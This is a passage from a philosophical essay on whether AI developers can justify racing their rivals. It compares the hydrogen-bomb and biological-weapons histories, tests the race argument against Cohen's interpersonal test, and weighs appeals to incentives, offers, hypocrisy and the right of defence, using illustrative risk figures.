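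The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Its members thought an imaginative effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but they all hoped nobody would develop it. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. These six doubted the Soviet Union would have one within a decade, and thought that even if it did, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

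The other two members present, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wrote a separate annex. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They were proposing conditional restraint, with a way to check compliance. The committee had explained that nobody could be confident a design worked without a test explosion, and Fermi and Rabi thought other countries could probably detect one. According to Galison and Bernstein, Fermi reluctantly believed that America would have to build the bomb if the Soviets did.

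President Truman never considered that plan. McGeorge Bundy (1982) described in The New York Review of Books how Truman decided. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told Truman that it would be intolerable if only the Soviet Union had the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. On January 31, 1950, Truman met for seven minutes with the three officials he had asked for advice. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and when they all nodded he said, "we have no choice. We'll go ahead."

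Truman asked whether the Russians *could* build the bomb, but the argument for racing depends on the stronger claim that they *would* build it whatever the United States did, even if it proposed that neither side test one. Bundy found that no representative of either government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. The American public could not raise the question either, because Truman kept the debate secret and decided before it could become public.

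The Soviets were already working on a hydrogen bomb. In *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, Goncharov used Soviet archives to show that Moscow had ordered research on one in June 1948, more than a year and a half before Truman's decision. The order came after the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over details of American research, which Soviet leaders took as evidence that the United States might be making major advances. So the prediction was right, but the Soviets were partly responding to the Americans, as AI companies often respond to one another.

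Truman's announcement seems to have added to the Soviet Union's urgency. Four days later a Soviet committee met to discuss how to speed up the work, and on February 26 the government approved a detailed plan, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*. The United States exploded its first true hydrogen bomb, a huge experimental device called Mike, on November 1, 1952. On August 12, 1953, the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. It tested a bomb of the more powerful American type on November 22, 1955, about six years after the six advisers had doubted that it would have one within ten years.

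#### Could the United States have waited?

The advisers may still have been right that waiting was safe. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of America's two nuclear weapons laboratories, tried to work out what would have happened if the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had not. He assumed that the Soviet test of August 1953 would have set off an American crash programme.

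| | First full American hydrogen bomb test | First full Soviet hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | November 1955 |

Even in the worst case, the two countries would have tested their bombs within months of each other. Turning a prototype into an arsenal takes years, and the United States could produce weapons faster. It would also have had its atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton bomb that was more powerful than the Soviet bomb of 1953.

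York thought the Soviets would probably have taken longer without an American test to show them that a better design existed. Goncharov's later research partly supports this view. He wrote that another large American test, in March 1954, convinced Soviet scientists that an effective design existed, and that they found its key principle within weeks. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggested they might have learned the secret earlier, from the fallout of the 1952 test. But Soviet scientists had begun looking for a two-stage design before the 1952 test, so they might not have needed as much help as York assumed.

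Bundy found York's technical argument persuasive but thought it left out politics. If an American president had held back and the Soviet Union had then appeared to take the lead, that president would have suffered enormous political damage.

#### Would Stalin have agreed?

Bundy believed that Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, racing and holding back alone, but complained that nobody offered him a third. The United States could have proposed a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil and would have allowed theoretical research to continue. Bundy thought this might have been a great missed opportunity, but he did not claim that Stalin would have accepted.

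Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending human rights, was much more pessimistic. In his memoirs he judged that Stalin's government would have seen any American decision to abandon or suspend work on the hydrogen bomb as a trick or as a sign of foolishness and weakness. Either way, it would have continued its own work, to avoid the trap or exploit the mistake.

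Sakharov's judgement deserves weight because he knew the Soviet programme from the inside and later campaigned for arms control, so he had no obvious wish to excuse the race. But he was a young physicist in 1950 and took no part in Stalin's decisions. He was also writing about the Americans giving up the bomb unilaterally, as the six advisers wanted, not about a shared ban that each side could check. Stalin's government, if it expected tricks, might have rejected a shared ban too, but it would have had less to fear from one.

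York hoped instead that the delay might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control, were in power. He thought this had "much less than an even chance" of leading to a deal. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed, without requiring inspectors, to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but by then both had hydrogen bombs. The treaty shows such a ban could work, but Stalin might still have refused to sign one.

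*Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, from the American Institute of Physics, quotes Sakharov recalling an "inner certainty" that his work was indispensable and calling his early position "practically a mirror image" of that of Edward Teller, the American bomb's leading advocate. Both men were right that the other side was building the bomb. But when two racers cite only each other, being right about the other does not show that either is justified.

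### Biological weapons

The United States tried restraint with biological weapons. By 1969 it had an arsenal of them, and its officials assumed that the Soviet Union did too, although their intelligence was thin. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using them. On November 25 of that year, President Nixon renounced them without waiting for a Soviet promise, and the United States then destroyed its stocks.

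Nixon's government thought it did not need to match whatever biological weapons the Soviets had, because nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. The biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that looked civilian but worked on weapons using diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence only in 1992.

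Of the three cases, this one best supports the view that rivals will build dangerous things anyway. The Soviet Union continued after the United States had stopped, and even after promising to stop too. The agreement had no inspections, and the violation went undetected for years.

American restraint might have had more influence if the Soviets had believed in it. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director and moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had just hidden their programme better. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, argued that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of secret weapons work. But the Soviet programme was decades old and its own scientists wanted to pursue genetic engineering, so it might have grown even if Moscow had believed the Americans.

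Even if Soviet officials believed that the Americans were cheating, they would have found it hard to justify the programme to the people it endangered. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. An official answering a victim's family honestly would have had to explain why the government was making a weapon it had promised not to make, and why it had lied about the deaths.

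### What three cases can show

We can't use these cases to estimate how often such predictions come true. They are famous partly because the weapons mattered, and historians have written far less about weapons that two countries considered and quietly dropped. Anyone could cite the German case to argue that racers exaggerate, or the biological weapons case to argue that rivals cheat.

These cases show that a government can be badly wrong for years about a rival it is studying closely, and that it can also be right. They also show that predicting a rival will have a weapon does little by itself to settle whether to build one. Truman and Nixon each expected the Soviet Union to have the weapon he was considering, yet Truman built it and Nixon gave it up. They differed mainly over what America would lose by going without it. Six of Truman's advisers had made an argument like Nixon's, that the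 country could deter an attack with the weapons it already had.

A prediction that a rival will build a weapon can be true even when building it is indefensible. An American who said in 1975 that the Soviets would go on making biological weapons was right, and had a good reason to invest in vaccines and detection. But the Soviets had no right to make the weapons, and a Soviet official could not have justified making them by predicting that his own government would do so.

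### How AI differs

Governments built all of these weapons in secret. Private companies build most advanced AI, and many more people can decide to stop, continue or speak up. Rotblat had to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland, while Jacob Coxon could explain publicly why he had left Anthropic. But a president can end a weapons programme by order, as Nixon did, whereas he would need the agreement of several companies, or a law that binds them all, to slow the AI industry.

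AI also has many peaceful uses. The General Advisory Committee knew of none for the hydrogen bomb, so giving it up would have meant losing only a weapon. AI companies would want to build useful systems even if they had no rivals, which makes it easier to believe that others will build AI anyway. That doesn't mean others will build the most dangerous systems, since a company can make money from a coding assistant without trying to build superintelligence. Peaceful uses also make it easier to cheat on an agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention allows research on vaccines, which helped Biopreparat pass as a civilian organisation.

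Rivals can learn about each other's AI more easily in one way, because companies sell it. Goudsmit had to follow an army to Strasbourg to find out what Heisenberg's colleagues had been doing, whereas anyone can try a new chatbot on the day it comes out. But companies sometimes hold systems back, as Google did with LaMDA. They can also test a powerful model in-house, without producing anything like the fallout that revealed the first Soviet atomic test. Fermi and Rabi's plan would therefore be harder to copy for AI, and inspectors would have to watch chips and data centres rather than look for fallout.

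Finally, a country without hydrogen bombs could still threaten to retaliate with atomic ones. York's case for waiting relied on this, and the same reasoning might apply to AI if the worry is that a hostile government will attack with it. But no threat of retaliation would deter an AI system that had escaped its developers' control. The leak at Sverdlovsk is a closer comparison for that danger, since it killed people in the country that was making the weapon.

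## Can racing be justified even if the argument fails the test?

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, regardless of who makes it. If the race argument is sound when a newspaper columnist makes it, it is just as sound when a racer makes it. The interpersonal test therefore seems to evaluate the speaker rather than the policy. A government deciding what to do about AI needs to know whether the argument is correct, even if we dislike hearing it from a racer.

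Cohen agreed that changing the speaker doesn't change the argument, but a sound argument can be incomplete. The argument the parents' friend gives doesn't address whether the kidnapper is justified. Cohen imagined the kidnapper giving it because a listener would then immediately ask about that.

A sound argument does more to justify racing than kidnapping, because a kidnapper can make his minor premise false by letting the child go. A racer with no influence over its rivals can reasonably take their racing into account. But it still has to defend the moral premise, that racing is the right response, to the people who will bear the risk.

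Neil, a commenter on Holbo's essay, thought that people can sensibly argue from predictions about themselves. A smoker might oppose a cut in cigarette taxes because he knows he would smoke more. This is a good example, but the smoker is trying to keep a restraint on himself. A company that reasoned this way would say, "Don't relax the rules, because we would go faster if you did." A company that opposes rules because it will race anyway is more like a smoker who wants cheap cigarettes because he will smoke anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic sound more like Neil's smoker when they ask for laws that would bind them.

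Holbo worried that Cohen had set the bar too high. Some people will reject Cohen's principles, just as some will reject Rawls's, so any replacement for the incentive argument might fall short in the same way. If every policy failed the test, we would learn nothing from the failure of the race argument. However, the test requires only that people could justify their conduct to one another, which is less than getting everyone to agree. Policies also fail it for different reasons. Laws against crime fail because of what criminals do, which doesn't count against the legislators. But when a racer makes the race argument, the person who can't justify his conduct may be the same person who is asking for the policy.

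Cohen also distinguished a bad argument for a policy from a bad policy. A policy shows a lack of justificatory community only if every argument for it fails the test, and even then it may have other merits. So racing might still be the best response to rivals who behave badly, or a better argument might support it.

### Citing the race as a fact

The parents of a kidnapped child should often pay the ransom, even though the kidnapper has no right to demand it. Similarly, people who aren't racing can treat other people's racing as a fact and support a policy because of it.

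An American voter with no ties to the AI industry might have to decide whether to support a national programme to build advanced AI quickly. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if companies race without the programme and 17 percent with it, because the government would insist on better security. If the companies slowed down, the risk would be 10 percent, but she can't vote for that. She has a good reason to vote for the programme, because it lowers the risk. But the companies can't cite her vote as permission to race, because it doesn't show that she accepts a 17 percent risk when they could have made it 10 percent.

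The poor are in a similar position in Cohen's tax case. They can say among themselves that accepting the low tax rate is entirely reasonable, because they need the money. But Cohen thought they couldn't tell the rich, "Your proposal is entirely reasonable," because the rich could work just as hard at the higher rate and still live well.

An ally of the United States that builds no advanced AI can use the argument in the same way as the voter. It might share intelligence with the American programme because it expects China to race and would rather China did not win. But some allies have more control over the race than others. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. If Dutch ministers say that the race will go on whatever they do, people can ask why they allow the sale of those machines.

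Regulators also control some of the conduct they predict. Cohen described a public health service that gives better care to patients who pay high fees, and uses some of the money to raise standards for everyone. This helps the poor, but only because incomes are already unequal. A hospital manager can't change that and may have good reason to take the fees. A finance minister who defends the scheme has more to explain, because taxes affect how unequal incomes are. Similarly, an American regulator can treat most of what Chinese companies do as fixed, but not what American companies do. If it says that strict testing is pointless because American developers will rush anyway, it also has to explain why it lets them rush.

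A government that starts a national programme becomes a racer too, so it can no longer say that "developers" will race as if they were all other people. The voters who supported the programme also become a small part of the race, and officials in China may cite their support as proof that America will race whatever China does.

Even a bystander can make the argument in an objectionable way. Cohen thought that telling parents to pay a ransom is usually innocent, but not when the speaker seems to see nothing wrong with the kidnapper's threat or talks about human dealings as if impersonal forces were at work. A columnist can predict that companies will race and still say that they shouldn't. But if she writes as if no one were choosing to race, she helps the companies avoid the question of whether they should.

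Racers can't claim the bystander's position. In the film *Ruthless People*, which Cohen mentions, kidnappers are outraged to learn that their victim's husband doesn't want to pay to get her back. Cohen compared them to rich people who accuse left-wing parties of not caring about the poor because those parties support high taxes. The rich can call such taxes foolish, given how they intend to respond, but they have no business being indignant. Likewise, a racer can warn that a moratorium would be unwise, given what it and its rivals would do, but it can hardly accuse the moratorium's supporters of not caring about safety.

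### Motives other than greed

So far the racers have given no reason for racing except that their rivals do. Estlund argued that people have many respectable reasons for not doing all they could for the worst off, and that Cohen had considered only one of them, self-interest. People may also favour their families, fulfil moral duties that outweigh the duty to help the poor, and sometimes pursue worthwhile aims that don't outweigh it.

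His main example is two brothers who share their family home. Paul earns $30,000 a year running a small restaurant, which he enjoys, while Peter does the housework, which he finds a burden. Paul has always dreamed of being a doctor in a poor area. If he had only himself to consider, he would do it for about $30,000. But he insists on $100,000, because with any less Peter could not pursue his dream of being a musician. Paul's high salary creates inequality, but he isn't greedy, because he thinks it would be unfair to improve his own life again while Peter, whose work has long benefited them both, remains worse off.

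Estlund concluded that we can't tell how selfish people are from the amount of inequality in their society. Nor can we tell how selfish AI developers are from how fast AI advances, since one engineer may stay at a racing company to pay for her mother's care and another because he hopes to cure a disease. Estlund's view also explains why nobody has to spend their life making AI safer. A gifted programmer who designs video games doesn't owe anyone an excuse, even though she could do more for the public by joining a safety team.

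However, these examples are about how much people have to do to help others, whereas racing puts others in danger. If Paul keeps his restaurant, some poor patients go without a doctor, but he hasn't made them ill. Suppose instead that he paid for Peter's music by skipping repairs to the restaurant's gas pipes, which might blow up the street. His love for Peter would explain his choice but wouldn't justify it to the neighbours.

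Estlund's example of an overriding duty supports this reply. A man who carelessly drives over his rich neighbour's prize garden has to repair it if the neighbour wants him to, even if he could have spent the time making free educational software. If he has to put a rich man's flowers before the needs of the poor, it would be strange if he could put his own projects before strangers' lives. Estlund also discussed only exceptions to the demands of social justice and left open whether morality in general allows similar ones. His argument gives us a reason to be less suspicious of racers' motives, but it doesn't give racers a right to endanger people.

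A company may also have duties to its customers, but these are a reason to keep existing systems running and have little to do with how quickly it builds the next one. If hospitals rely on its software, for example, it shouldn't suddenly switch the software off.

### An offer or a demand?

In *Incentives, Offers, and Community*, Harrison Frye defended incentives that are offered rather than demanded, because he thought offers promote an ideal of society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. For example, a remote village without a doctor might advertise a high salary to attract one. A doctor who accepts has not demanded the salary, and both sides are better off.

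A racer who practises conditional restraint, saying "I will slow down if you do," also seems to be making an offer. The rival is free to refuse, and if the rival accepts, both are safer. This is much more cooperative than saying "If you don't slow down, I will speed up."

But whether a proposal is a genuine offer depends partly on what the listener was already entitled to. Imagine two factories that dump waste into the same river. Treating the waste is expensive and neither owner wants to be undercut, so each tells the other that he will stop if the other does. Between the owners this is a fair offer. But the villagers downstream, who drink the water, will get clean water only when the owners reach an agreement, although they never agreed to drink dirty water and gain nothing from the factories' competition. If they have a right to clean water, the proposal offers them only what they were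 already owed.

AI companies that offer to slow down together are in the same position as the factory owners. They may be cooperating with each other, but the public is not a party to their agreement. A company that will slow down only if others do, and wants the public to treat this as a favour, has to show that people were not already entitled to be free of the risk.

Frye's distinction is more useful if the public makes the offer. Governments sometimes pay fishermen to scrap their boats when there are too few fish left, and they could pay AI companies to delay a training run or buy large amounts of a safer product. This might be wise even if the companies deserved no payment, and a company could accept without shame. But if a company announced that it would go on endangering people until somebody paid it to stop, it would be making a demand, and people could ask it the same question that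 the parents in Cohen's example ask the kidnapper. Government payments might also lead new companies to start dangerous projects in order to be paid to end them, just as ransoms may encourage kidnapping.

### Can a hypocrite be right?

Racers often criticise one another for racing, and many philosophers think that people lose their standing to blame others for faults they share. A defender of racing might therefore suspect that the interpersonal test detects only hypocrisy. If so, racing could still be justified, because a policy can be right even if a hypocrite recommends it.

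Frick (2016), in *What we owe to hypocrites*, connects contractualism with the way a justification can depend on who gives it. According to contractualism, whose best-known defender is T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Contractualists think we must be able to justify our actions to each person they affect. Hypocrites pose a difficulty for this view because, if their own conduct prevents them from making certain complaints, we might seem to owe them less of a justification than we owe other people.

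The difficulty would give racers a convenient excuse. Suppose that Alpha and Beta are both racing and that each endangers the whole world. Beta's managers can hardly complain about Alpha, so Alpha might conclude that it doesn't have to justify itself to Beta. But even if that is true of the managers, their children and the people who live across the street from Beta's offices haven't raced. They and everyone else outside the race have as strong a complaint against both companies as before.

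A hypocrite's criticism can also be correct. China's commerce ministry answered the American accusations about distillation by charging Washington with a double standard. That charge could be fair even if Chinese companies had done everything the Americans accused them of. Similarly, Alpha can't refute Beta's warning about dangerous AI by pointing out that Beta builds it.

The test doesn't depend on hypocrisy, since even a kidnapper who isn't a hypocrite fails it. And an executive who privately thinks all talk of AI risk is nonsense could still give the public a good justification for her company's conduct, if the company is as careful as she says. Her insincerity would be a fault, but the public could check the company's conduct and find the justification adequate.

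### What could a racer add?

Cohen's managers could supplement the incentive argument with appeals to desert or entitlement, but these help racers less. A company may deserve its profits because its staff worked hard, but that is a weak justification to offer a stranger whose life the company puts at risk. The company might also say that people are entitled to use their own labour and property as they like. But even Nozick, who defended such entitlements in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought that others could forbid activities that might seriously harm them, as long as they compensated the people who lost by the ban.

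Consent would be a better addition if the company had it. Its investors and employees have accepted some risk, and perhaps so have voters who support a national programme. Most people in the world have not had the chance to accept or refuse it. People can't consent to a risk they don't know about, and Rendall and colleagues warn that racing is likely to encourage secrecy, which makes a serious public debate about the risks harder.

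The most promising addition to the argument is a right to defend other people. Anyone who sees a man attacking a child may use force to stop him, although hitting him would otherwise be wrong. A racer might say it is protecting the public in the same way, from a reckless company or an oppressive state that would build AI first. Amodei gives this kind of reason when he says authoritarian states must not build it first. Unlike an appeal to profit, it is a reason that people at risk could share.

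A right of defence has limits familiar from law and everyday morality. Someone must be threatening serious wrong, and the defender must have some chance of preventing it and no safer way to do so. The harm the defender does must not be out of proportion to the harm prevented.

Whether a rival's AI is a threat of this kind depends on what the rival could do with it. Falling behind in an ordinary market is not the same as being attacked. The claim of self-defence also fails if each side is racing only to defend itself against the other, because then neither is an attacker. Both may have good reason to be afraid, but they need a way to reassure each other. A racer that provoked its rival has a weaker claim to self-defence, like a man who starts a fight and then hits back.

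To show that racing is necessary, the racer has to consider other ways to stop the rival, such as protecting its own models from theft, supporting controls on chips or helping to negotiate an agreement. These might not work, but a racer that hasn't seriously tried them doesn't know whether it needs to race.

This defence also requires that racing make people safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that their arguments against racing from national self-interest also undermine the view that racing is morally appropriate. A country could in principle have a duty to do something that is bad for itself, such as fighting a war to save another country. But if racing makes accidents and war more likely everywhere, as they argue, it endangers the people it is supposed to protect.

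A frightened government will find it hard to judge whether racing is proportionate to the threat. Rendall and colleagues think that a race could push officials to tolerate a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI if they saw falling behind a rival as unacceptable. These officials may be right that defeat would be terrible, but they would still have to weigh how likely and how bad it is against the risk of losing control.

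### Defending some people by endangering others

The right to defend others is mainly a right to harm the attacker, who has made himself liable to it. Racing is very different, because the danger of an AI accident falls on everyone rather than especially on the rival. That includes people who have attacked nobody and never asked for protection.

We sometimes accept risks to bystanders. A police officer who chases a murderer through a town at high speed endangers pedestrians who haven't agreed to it, and she may be right to do so. If one of them asks her why, she can tell him that he is safer in a town where murderers don't get away. She is following public rules, her supervisor can call off the chase, and a court can decide whether she drove too dangerously. She would have a much weaker answer if she were chasing a bicycle thief, or if the murderer were speeding only because she was behind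 him.

An AI company can give parts of this answer to people in its own country, if the law there allows outsiders to stop it. It can say much less to foreigners, because no supervisor can call off a race between countries. Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is difficult beyond a state's borders.

The race may not make foreigners safer, either. Suppose China will build advanced AI in any case and the United States is deciding whether to race against it. The invented figures below give an American's and a Peruvian's chances of suffering a disaster, either because the winner dominates their country or because somebody loses control of an AI system. For simplicity, the two dangers never occur together, so we can add their probabilities.

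| | Domination | Loss of control | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, if the United States doesn't race | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| American, if it races | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| Peruvian, if the United States doesn't race | 6% | 5% | 11% |
| Peruvian, if the United States races | 5% | 8% | 13% |

Racing makes the American safer, since she has much less to fear from her own government than from China's. The Peruvian gains little from an American victory, because either winner might dominate Peru, and he faces the same extra danger of an accident. An American official could truthfully tell Americans that racing protects them, but would have to tell Peruvians that it puts them at greater risk for the sake of Americans.

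The totals look bad for racing as well. About 340 million people live in the United States and nearly 8 billion elsewhere. If everyone outside the country were in the Peruvian's position, racing would spare about 10 million Americans on average and harm nearly 160 million other people. Governments may give extra weight to their own citizens, but few people would think that protecting those citizens justifies this much harm to foreigners.

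Bradley and Saad criticised a similar appeal to the greater good in their story about Emma, the copied brain. They observed that people have committed many atrocities by harming outsiders in the name of their own group's interests. In their view, we rightly set an extremely high bar for harming some people to possibly benefit others, so our first response to such proposals should be scepticism. Their case differs slightly because the company certainly harms Emma, whereas racing only might harm the Peruvian and might also bring him better medicine. But someone else has still decided that he should bear the extra risk.

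The appeal to defence would succeed if the figures were different. Suppose an American victory would reduce the Peruvian's risk of domination from 6 percent to 1 percent. His total risk would then fall from 11 to 9 percent, and an American official could honestly tell him that racing made him safer too. If the official could also show that the United States had no safer option, he would have answered the Peruvian's question. The race argument would no longer be naked, and it would justify the American part in the race both to Americans and to outsiders like the Peruvian.

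Defence would still not be a comprehensive justification for the American programme, because it depends on China's racing, and anyone who calls the programme a defence must think that China's racing is wrong. The United States would be responding to wrongdoing, like the parents who pay a ransom or a country that needs a police force.

If the total risk to Peruvians rose, the United States could try to make up for it, for instance by letting Peruvian inspectors into its laboratories or promising Peru a share of the benefits. If Peru were free to refuse the offer and accepted it, its people would have a say in the risk they were running. But Peru can't accept on behalf of other countries, and a government's agreement is only a rough substitute for the agreement of each person it represents.

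A right of defence also ends when the threat does. A passer-by who has pulled an attacker off a child may not keep hitting him. Rotblat followed this rule when he left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb. A racer that claims to be defending the public should therefore be able to say what evidence about its rivals would lead it to stop.
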